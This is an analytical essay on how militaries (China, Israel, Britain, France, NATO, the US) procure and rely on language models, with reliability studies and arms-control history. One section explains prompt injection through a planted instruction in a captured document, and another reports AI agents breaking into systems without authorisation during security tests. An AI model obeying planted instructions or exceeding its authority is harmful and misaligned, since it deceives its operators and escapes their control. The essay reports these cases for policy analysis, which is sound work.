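Most of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI comes from procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. In a tender, or request for proposals, a unit describes what it wants and invites bids, and an award notice names the winner. Neither shows that the supplier delivered the product, that it worked or that soldiers use it. The PLA also presumably doesn't advertise its most secret purchases.

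The PLA buys AI from the commercial sector as well as from its traditional suppliers. *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA sought AI for uses ranging from command to targeting. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least twice. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still took eleven of the top fifteen places, but close to three-quarters of the 338 were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. The data end just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so they provide little evidence about frontier language models.

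In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. About a dozen Chinese military tenders that year named DeepSeek and one named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model, according to IBTimes UK (2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, counted "dozens" of documents in six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters couldn't authenticate every tender that Jamestown had seen, so "about a dozen" is the safer figure.

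Either number is tiny on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. But counting tenders may miss a lot of use, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and a unit with its own servers could install one without buying anything.

The PLA's use of these models is harder to establish. Taiwan News (2025), summarising Reuters, wrote that China had been using DeepSeek to develop autonomous weapons, and mentioned robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets. The Reuters text reprinted in Taipei Times (2025) is more cautious. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built, and it noted that a patent doesn't necessarily describe working technology. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA experts imagine using DeepSeek throughout command, communications, intelligence and reconnaissance, but this is still debated and some institutions are sceptical.

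The findings from 2026 are broader but have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article in which three CSET researchers reviewed three years of PLA procurement requests. The requests showed interest in unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, deepfakes and the selection of targets on land, at sea and in space. CSET researchers also report requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and conclude in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. They wrote this before the full study was published, while arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

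Before DeepSeek, some Chinese military researchers used an American model. Reuters reported in 2024 that developers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions and help with intelligence work. They trained the tool, called ChatBIT, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is a small amount of data, and nobody has shown that an operational unit used it. But it probably wasn't an isolated case. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry have built intelligence tools on both foreign and Chinese companies' models.

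Analysts cited by Reuters see the PLA's turn to DeepSeek as a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign technology. That may well be a motive, but DeepSeek was also one of the best open-weight models in the world, and the leading American developers don't sell to China. A Chinese officer who cared only about capability would have made the same choice. Chips are a better test because China's own are weaker. According to Reuters, the PLA and its affiliates have continued to use and look for Nvidia chips, including types that the US forbids companies to sell to China, though Reuters couldn't tell whether they had stockpiled those chips before the restrictions. The PLA seems to accept foreign technology when it is better and available.

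### Israel

The best wartime usage figures for any country other than the United States come from a February 2025 Associated Press investigation, based on internal company information and interviews that included six current and former members of the Israeli army. In March 2024, the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to the AP story in Fortune (2025). *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, the Irish Examiner's version of the story, adds that the data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to over 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and that its use of those servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

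The military had presumably used very little commercial AI before the war, so the 200-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds. The peak came two months after OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare", though the figures don't show that the policy change caused it.

Much of the work was intelligence processing. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* (2026) describes reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, and that analysts could then check the results against Israel's own AI targeting systems. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used stored phone calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it supplied AI to the defence ministry, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people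 in Gaza, Fortune reported.

That August the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Sources cited by Lawfare said the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure "to bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls". People in the unit spoke of "a million calls an hour". The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a data centre in the Netherlands.

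Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and said that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the calls more than six weeks earlier. AURDIP's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a repost of the Guardian's report, cites sources who said the data left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article.

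The same sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered questions about this from the Guardian or CBS News, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the calls went. Amazon is a plausible destination because it and Google already hold Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. Geekweek's *Microsoft zwolnił szefa w Izraelu. Chmura Azure inwigilowała Palestyńczyków*, a Polish report from May 2026, says the army as a whole uses both companies' services without hindrance.

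Microsoft completed its review in 2026 and found support for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. But according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), Microsoft and its law firm examined only the company's own business records. They didn't look at what the military had stored because Microsoft held that customer privacy forbade it. The evidence that the archive contained material from mass surveillance therefore still comes from the Guardian's sources. Microsoft's terms already prohibited this use, but the company learned of it from the newspaper.

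Microsoft withdrew services from only one unit of the Israeli military, and most of them were ordinary cloud services. The case shows that a supplier can enforce a usage policy against a foreign intelligence service, though it doesn't show that the intelligence service lost much as a result.

The Guardian and +972 reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was also training its own model on intercepted Arabic conversations, because commercial models had been trained mainly on written text and handled spoken dialects poorly. For that job, a model that is weaker overall but trained on the right data might be more useful than the strongest commercial one.

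### Britain

Britain had better access to Mythos than any other foreign state, but that access was for testing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that Britain's testing body, AISI, was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model in April 2026. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Its access doesn't show that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, could use Mythos for its own work.

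After Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under the June export order, the British government asked for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington's answer was "zero chance". In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had become a critical weakness for national security. The minister who replied didn't address the security question directly but said that Britain should develop "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The aim seems to be to give Britain something to bargain with if it can't build a frontier model.

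In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to Minval Politika, a Russian-language site that relays the story. Then, on September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, leaving AISI without access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official explaining that "they're American companies" and saying that the policy covered every new frontier model. However, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a letter from AISI's director cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. US officials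 may have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

By October the White House had relented after British lobbying, LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

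None of this has turned Britain away from American suppliers. Its defence ministry announced a large partnership with Palantir in September 2025. Officials' worries about losing access also suggest that they want more of the strongest models.

### France

France is the clearest case of a Western state that put control first. On December 16, 2025, its armed forces ministry concluded a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models. The agreement runs for three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. All the armed forces, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, may use Mistral's models. Mistral will adapt the models with defence data and install them on French infrastructure for "full control over critical data and technologies", according to its LinkedIn statement,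 quoted in CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

When the French Ministry of the Armed Forces began working with Mistral in March 2025, it said the purpose was leadership and technological sovereignty for French defence. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* quotes the ministry calling the company one of the world leaders in generative AI. But Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones on public benchmarks, and the ministry hasn't published a comparison on military tasks.

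The reported uses are ambitious. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, an article based on an interview with the ministry's AI agency, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running the Pendragon robotic unit. For general office work, the ministry has had its own portal, GenIAl, since December 2024. LeMagIT reports that the portal runs open-weight models, which staff replace regularly, and that it passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025.

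France's pursuit of sovereignty has also lost it some support. Paris sought European money for Arcadia, a command and control system that Mistral, Thales and Safran are working on, but got none because the project seemed "too typically French", according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). A French system makes France less dependent on the United States, but Poland or Italy would still depend on a foreign supplier if they used it.

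France is in as much of a hurry as the Pentagon. Its arms procurement agency is rewriting contract clauses to force suppliers to deliver systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from the defence ministry's own AI agency, La Lettre reported in November (*French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI*, 2026).

### NATO, Ukraine and Russia

NATO, by contrast, bought a version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations. Its communications agency finalised the purchase in March 2025, six months after defining the requirement, and NATO called it one of the fastest in its history. NATO's announcement mentioned large language models but didn't name them. Members therefore share a targeting platform from a company under American jurisdiction, though some are also paying for national alternatives.

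There is much less evidence about Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine's digital ministry and the telephone company Kyivstar chose Gemma, Google's open-weight family, as the base for a national language model. This lets Ukraine keep sensitive data in the country without training a model from scratch, but the project is mainly civilian and provides little evidence about AI use at the front.

Russia appears to have used a Chinese model much as Chinese researchers used an American one. In July 2025 Ukraine's government cyber team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LameHug that sends written requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder and runs the commands it returns. The commands collect information about the infected computer and search it for documents. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. CERT-UA is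 on one side of the war, but other security researchers could check its technical finding by examining the program. The model was about eight months old at the time, and the task would hardly have needed a newer one.

### Bans on foreign models

Western governments have their own rules against foreign models. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes. Texas's governor cited "data-harvesting AI", and New York's governor cited surveillance and censorship. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices at about the same time.

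These bans made officials give up a capable product, but an American agency that can't use DeepSeek can choose from several stronger models. A country with no frontier developer of its own would lose more than the United States if it banned American models too. The New York ban was aimed at DeepSeek's application, which sends what users type to China. An agency that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers avoids that danger, though the model might still have biases or hidden faults that testers miss.

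### What control is worth

A foreign supplier can expose a state's secrets as well as cut off its access to a model. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that American cloud companies are subject to American law wherever their servers are, so US authorities could demand data stored in Britain. A state that uses a foreign model is also bound by the developer's limits on its use. But the risk of a sudden cut-off became concrete in June 2026, and a rough calculation shows when that risk alone would justify using a weaker model.

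Suppose a foreign model is worth F a year to a government and a domestic one is worth D. Each year, access to the foreign model ends with probability q. If it ends, the government loses that year's value and a further C, because its staff and software depended on the model. On average the foreign model yields (1 − q)F − qC a year, so the domestic one is better when q > (F − D)/(F + C).

Suppose F is 10 and D is 7. If a cut-off causes no disruption (C = 0), the domestic model is better only when q exceeds 30%. If the disruption does as much harm as a year's use of the model does good (C = 10), the threshold falls to 15%, and at C = 20 it is 10%. C could be very large for a military, because a government is most likely to fall out with its supplier's government in a crisis, when it also most needs the model. A few weeks without Mythos 5 might therefore have changed the right choice for some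 states, even though the model was as good as before.

A government can also buy the foreign model and keep a domestic one ready. It then gets (1 − q)F + qD, less the expense of maintaining both. At q = 15%, that is 9.55 before that expense, compared with 7 for the domestic model alone. The risk of a cut-off is therefore a good reason to have a domestic model, but a much weaker reason to use only that model. In Computer Weekly, Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund recommends a similar approach under the name "managed interdependence". Only a fear of leaks or hidden faults would justify excluding the foreign model completely, and that fear is strongest in intelligence work.

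### Restraint or another form of competition?

France's choice of Mistral counts somewhat against the claim that procurement follows capability, because France could probably have had a stronger American model on a network cut off from the internet. NATO's communications agency bought a cloud of this kind from Google in November 2025. Nobody abroad could switch off a model running on such a network, though its supplier could stop sending new versions. After a year without updates, the model would handle tasks between a third and an eighth as long as the newest model could, by the doubling times used earlier. That is a drawback, but the model would still take a while to fall behind a domestic one that was weaker to begin with.

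France seems to have accepted a less capable model for a political reason, so the claim has to be weaker for states with a domestic developer good enough to rely on. A model is more "useful" to a state that controls it, and one could defend the stronger claim on that basis, but if usefulness can include anything a government values, no purchase could contradict the claim.

France and China have refused a supplier without showing restraint about what they use AI for. France has not announced that it is giving up any type of military use for the sake of sovereignty, and its ministry hopes that Mistral will catch up. China is working on the full range of uses with the models it has.

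For the risks that worry AI safety researchers, this kind of competition may even be worse than buying American. A slightly weaker model in a command system can do slightly less harm, but every state that insists on its own developer adds another team to the race, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, five teams took far greater risks than two. Sovereignty also removes an outside check. Microsoft could close Unit 8200's account because the unit depended on a foreign company with its own rules and employees to answer to. No foreign company can cut off a ministry that runs a national model on national computers, and a domestic developer with one very large customer is poorly placed to try.

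## When does a military choose a weaker model, or none?

France accepted a weaker model for the sake of control. A military that isn't worried about control could still avoid the strongest model, because a wrong answer can kill its own troops or start a war, and an enemy will work hard to cause wrong answers. A prudent commander might therefore prefer an older system whose faults the staff know to a stronger one whose faults nobody has found yet. If so, self-interest would keep frontier models away from weapons without any treaty. There should also be evidence of this, such as models that armed forces turned down or withdrew after something went wrong.

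### Wrong answers that look right

A language model writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. The most likely text is often true, but when the model lacks good information, it can still produce a plausible sentence in the same confident tone. For example, it may invent a cargo for a ship it has no information about, where a database would return no result.

Intelligence agencies have known about this problem for years, but the CIA used such models anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said they were best treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". By then, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that ran several companies' models. The CIA restricted it to unclassified and commercially available data.

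A model can also repeat history when it should be reasoning. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describe Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. This matters because a crisis is most dangerous when it departs from the historical record.

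*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures on military tasks. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The best closed models mostly kept to the law of war. Models small enough to run on field equipment broke it in nearly 70% of the cases where a legal limit applied. Decisions also became much worse when the researchers compressed the models to save memory or withheld information. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first reduced the violations.

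*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. The models tolerated more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. These models are now old, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts drawn from US military doctrine and also found "systematic failures".

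These tests don't measure a model's error rate inside Maven, and no such figure is public. But *WARBENCH* weakens the case for choosing a weaker model, because the strongest models it tested broke the law least. Unreliability is a good reason not to use any model for a task, though once a commander has decided to use one, it is a reason to choose the best available.

A military that wanted to wait for proof of reliability would also need to decide what counts as proof. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each US service sets its own threshold for sufficient test evidence and need not accept another's results. Courtney also quotes Hegseth's January memo, which orders a funding review for exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. An officer who leaves AI out of an exercise may therefore lose funding for it.

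### Fifty errors in a thousand targets

Suppose 95% of the targets a system proposes are correct. A list of 1,000 then contains about 50 errors, and the officers who review it have to find them among 950 correct entries. If they catch 90% of the errors, five wrong targets remain, and if they catch half, 25 remain.

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how long they spend on each target. At half an hour each, reviewing the list of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for 63 people. Ten people would have less than five minutes per target, enough to read the file but probably not to obtain a new photograph and compare it with the old one. More time to reread the file won't catch every error. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated database will confirm the mistake, and outdated data led to the school strike in Minab.

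Trust in the machine lowers the catch rate further. Someone who has found 19 correct targets for every wrong one will tend to expect the next to be correct too, which psychologists call automation bias. A better model can strengthen this bias. Suppose that at 95% accuracy the list contains 50 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, so ten get through. At 99% accuracy the list would contain only ten errors, and equally careful reviewers would miss two. If they relaxed and caught only 40%, they would miss six. If they stopped checking, all ten would get through, as many as with the weaker model.

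A developer's accuracy figure may also measure something other than the share of proposed targets that are real. If software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military, and labels 95% of each kind correctly, it finds 950 of the military vehicles but also flags 4,950 civilian ones, so about five out of six proposed targets are wrong. A commander therefore needs to know how often a proposed target is correct, which depends on how rare real targets are.

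Thorough review would catch many of these errors, but it would use up the time the software was supposed to save. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, Dave Prakash, who directs AI governance at the contractor Booz Allen, said that if Space Force personnel have to repeat the work by hand to check the AI, "I'm not actually making any labor savings."

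### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises CNN's September 18 story, which relied on four anonymous sources.

An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready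 when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

Human review worked here, but only at the last stage, after several people had accepted a report that looked like any other. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but couldn't say whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that one former official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

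Nobody has reported that the command withdrew the chatbot or restricted its use after this incident, which suggests that near-disasters don't necessarily make militaries hold back. The incident could increase demand for stronger models. The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models invent facts less often than older, cheaper chatbots, so an officer could reasonably conclude that the analyst needed a better model.

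### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A model might also give advice that is accurate but dangerous. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that didn't have to match the action. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

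At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose one of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline it was restrained and lost every game, but with one it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. A military that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

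Payne's results extend a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler simulated conflicts. The concern predates ChatGPT. A Stanford HAI policy brief on Rivera's research mentions a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Payne calls his simulated scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A deployed model would more likely summarise intelligence or draft options for people who have their own fears and can ignore it. His games don't show whether a model that escalates as a player would also give aggressive advice.

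Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. That is a good objection to using the games to predict human behaviour, but a buyer wants to know about the models. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which deals mostly with threats and resolve and much less with how to accept a defeat.

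League and Dawson suspect the design of Payne's games instead. In their own wargame, the two sides avoided war until the researchers gave one of them an explicit objective, to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's games mattered. If they are right about objectives, that isn't very reassuring, because a military staff nearly always has one.

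No military has publicly rejected a model because of such studies. American policy already required a person to take part in decisions to use nuclear weapons before Payne's results came out, and that rule doesn't stop a model from advising the person.

### Leaks, planted instructions and inference

Militaries have acted on security concerns more than on any other objection. The simplest danger is that staff type secrets into a public chatbot, since the company then holds those secrets and a hacker might steal them. Approved software can also leak data after its maker adds AI to it. MeriTalk quotes Brandon Dixon, co-founder of a security company, on a hospitality business whose personnel staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after Meta had added its AI there. Armed forces can prevent most such leaks by running the model on a closed network, which delays adoption but doesn't rule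 out a strong model.

A closed network gives less protection against manipulated inputs. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to the model in material it will read. For example, an enemy could let US forces capture a document containing an instruction for any AI system to classify a certain unit as friendly. A human analyst would find the instruction odd, but a model may not distinguish it from its user's orders. An attacker can also poison a model's training data. According to Courtney, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 names prompt injection, tampering, data leakage and jailbreaks among the threats. Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy against them, but did not tell it to stop using the models in the meantime.

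Inference is harder to deal with. A model might combine ordinary records into a sensitive conclusion, such as which units are least ready for action. The new text doesn't automatically carry the right classification, and the user may not be cleared to see it. A stronger model can infer more from less information, but avoiding strong models wouldn't solve the problem, since an enemy can run its own on whatever has been published or stolen.

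### Did the agents' break-ins change any purchase?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. This should alarm military buyers, because an agent that exceeds the limits of a test might also exceed those of an operation.

The Pentagon has not visibly changed its purchases in response to the break-ins. It added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31 and kept moving classified work to Claude's replacements, including OpenAI's models. In November the head of its GenAI Task Force described building agents with military units on GenAI.mil and Maven, according to MeriTalk. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost two months later than OpenAI had forecast, but no official has linked the delay to the break-ins. Officials may have tightened contract terms or agent permissions without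 saying so. Some buyers may have seen the break-ins as proof that the agents were good at hacking.

### The Space Force pause of 2023

The US Space Force is the clearest case of an armed service refusing generative AI. In a September 29, 2023 memo, its chief technology officer, Lisa Costa, barred staff from using such tools on government computers without formal approval. KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* gives the official reason as "data aggregation risks". Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the memo also raised concerns about cybersecurity and procurement rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* lists another concern from the memo, whether users could trace and verify the answers.

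Costa acted before any known accident, even though she expected the technology to "revolutionize our workforce". Her critics immediately pointed to competition. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, said that any delay risked losing ground to China.

Costa planned to issue new guidance within 30 days, but the Space Force doesn't seem to have announced when the pause ended. By June 2024, a little over eight months after the memo, staff could use NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory had released for the Air Force and Space Force. In February 2025, a Space Force official described the pause as past and said the service had "done so much" since. Staff were using the chatbot for performance reviews and other reports, and the official hoped that AI would one day let one person control several satellites.

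The pause therefore lasted between eight and 17 months. It was real avoidance, and for a time the service preferred a government-run chatbot to the commercial tools it had barred. The pause ended once the government had a tool on its own network and rules for using it, although no one had solved the problem of invented answers.

Chinese officers expressed similar doubts that year. Two PLA researchers wrote that ChatGPT was "still a black-box model" that might generate attacks or harm its users. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research body, which concluded that the PLA wanted to be first to use generative AI widely in battle but would not do so "until they can fully trust the technology". That forecast may still hold for battlefield use, but within two years the PLA was asking for tools based on DeepSeek despite its distrust.

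### Small models on drones

When a military puts a small model on a drone, the reason is usually that a stronger one would not fit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to 4 bits each, it needs 4 gigabytes, which a small computer can hold. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes even after the same compression, and the chips to run it would use far more power than a small drone's battery can supply. The drone could instead connect to a larger model in a data centre, but even if nobody jams the link, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer.

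Specialised training can recover some of the lost ability. In *SALUTE* (2026), a model trained on defence material did better on all eight tasks than two general 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. On one artillery question, the general models chose a plausible wrong answer that used the right military terms. The comparison doesn't show that a small specialised model can beat a frontier model. The small general models in *WARBENCH* also had the worst legal record, so a force that let a small language model on a weapon choose targets would be relying on the kind of model least able to make legal judgements. Most drones avoid this problem because their software only recognises images.

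Using a small model on a drone would count as avoidance only if the military kept it after a stronger one could run on the same drone. No such case is public. The same military may also use a frontier model in a data centre to plan the mission and a small one on the drone to fly it.

League and Dawson recommend storing models locally for classified wargames, and accept that this means going without the newest ones. Their reasons are security and preventing a developer's update from changing the models halfway through a study. This makes sense for research, where repeatable results matter more than the best answer, but a commander in a war has the opposite priority.

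### What better models would change

Some of these reasons for holding back will fade as models improve, and others will grow stronger. (National control, slow approval and scarce computing power also lead militaries to use weaker models, but not because they distrust the strong ones.)

| Reason to hold back | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|
| Invented facts and poor legal judgement | Weakens it, because errors become rarer |
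| The labour of checking | Weakens it, if users accept spot checks |
| Size and power use on a weapon | Weakens it, as small models and chips improve |
| Outdated source data | Little change, unless the model compares sources |
| Leaks to outsiders | No change, since they depend on where the model runs |
| Escalation | Unknown, since training and instructions both matter |
| Planted instructions | Mixed, because a better model may be harder to fool but can do more damage once fooled |
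| Reviewers' trust in the machine | Strengthens it |
| Secrets inferred from ordinary data | Strengthens it |
| Agents that exceed their authority | Probably strengthens it, because a more capable agent can get round more controls |

Armed forces that have publicly held back have mostly cited problems that better models or secure hosting would fix. The Space Force worried about data and unverifiable answers, and the PLA's researchers wanted a system they could trust. Such concerns can delay adoption by a year or two, until a military buys a better product. Other reasons for restraint grow stronger as models improve. To act on those, a military would have to refuse a model for being too capable or too convincing, just when it looked most useful and made the fewest visible mistakes.

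## Could states agree to abstain together?

A state that holds back from AI on its own has to worry that its rivals won't. In the version of the earlier game where the outcome depends on trust, an agreement could remove that worry as long as both sides believed in it. States have made such agreements about other weapons, and one held through most of a world war.

### Weapons that states gave up and weapons they kept

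*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. Poison gas is perhaps its most instructive case, because states had banned it before both world wars but armies used it widely only in the first.

In 1899 European powers agreed not to fire projectiles filled with asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the French and British lines. Germany then argued that a canister wasn't a projectile. Britain was using chlorine too within months. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead.

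In the Second World War all the major powers had stocks of poison gas, but they hardly used it in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1925 treaty against gas helped but wasn't decisive. By 1939 armies knew that gas wouldn't win a battle and that the enemy would retaliate in kind.

States later banned possession as well, of biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. By 2022 they had destroyed 99% of declared chemical stocks under international inspection. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a new weapons programme that continued into the 1990s.

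The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held so far, although many armed forces could build them. States agreed to it before anyone had fielded such a weapon, and it still allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, so armies gave up little.

Limits on submarine warfare failed. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only advantage, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarine crews mostly obeyed the rules at first in 1914. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on approaching submarines, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. Governments reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936. When war began in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow them but loosened the order within weeks.

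Restraint in bombing cities lasted only a little longer. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, saying the city was defended, but it held back against Britain, which could retaliate. On the night of August 24, 1940, some German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and both sides soon abandoned restraint. The rule had allowed attacks on military targets near cities, but crews couldn't bomb accurately enough to avoid hitting houses.

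### What made restraint possible

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that arms control works when states want it and can carry it out. They break this down into six conditions:

- Military value. States rarely give up a weapon that offers a decisive or unique advantage. This matters most.
- Horribleness. A weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes a crisis unstable is easier to restrict.
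- Clarity. Everyone can tell what the rule permits. "No gas" worked where "some gas" would have led to endless argument.
- Ability to comply. Forces can follow the rule in a real war without making the weapon useless.
- Verification. Each state can see whether the others comply, through inspectors or its own satellites and spies.
- Numbers. The fewer states that have to agree, the better.

They found that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a race in anti-satellite weapons without any written agreement. They think a state at war usually holds back because it fears the enemy will retaliate in kind.

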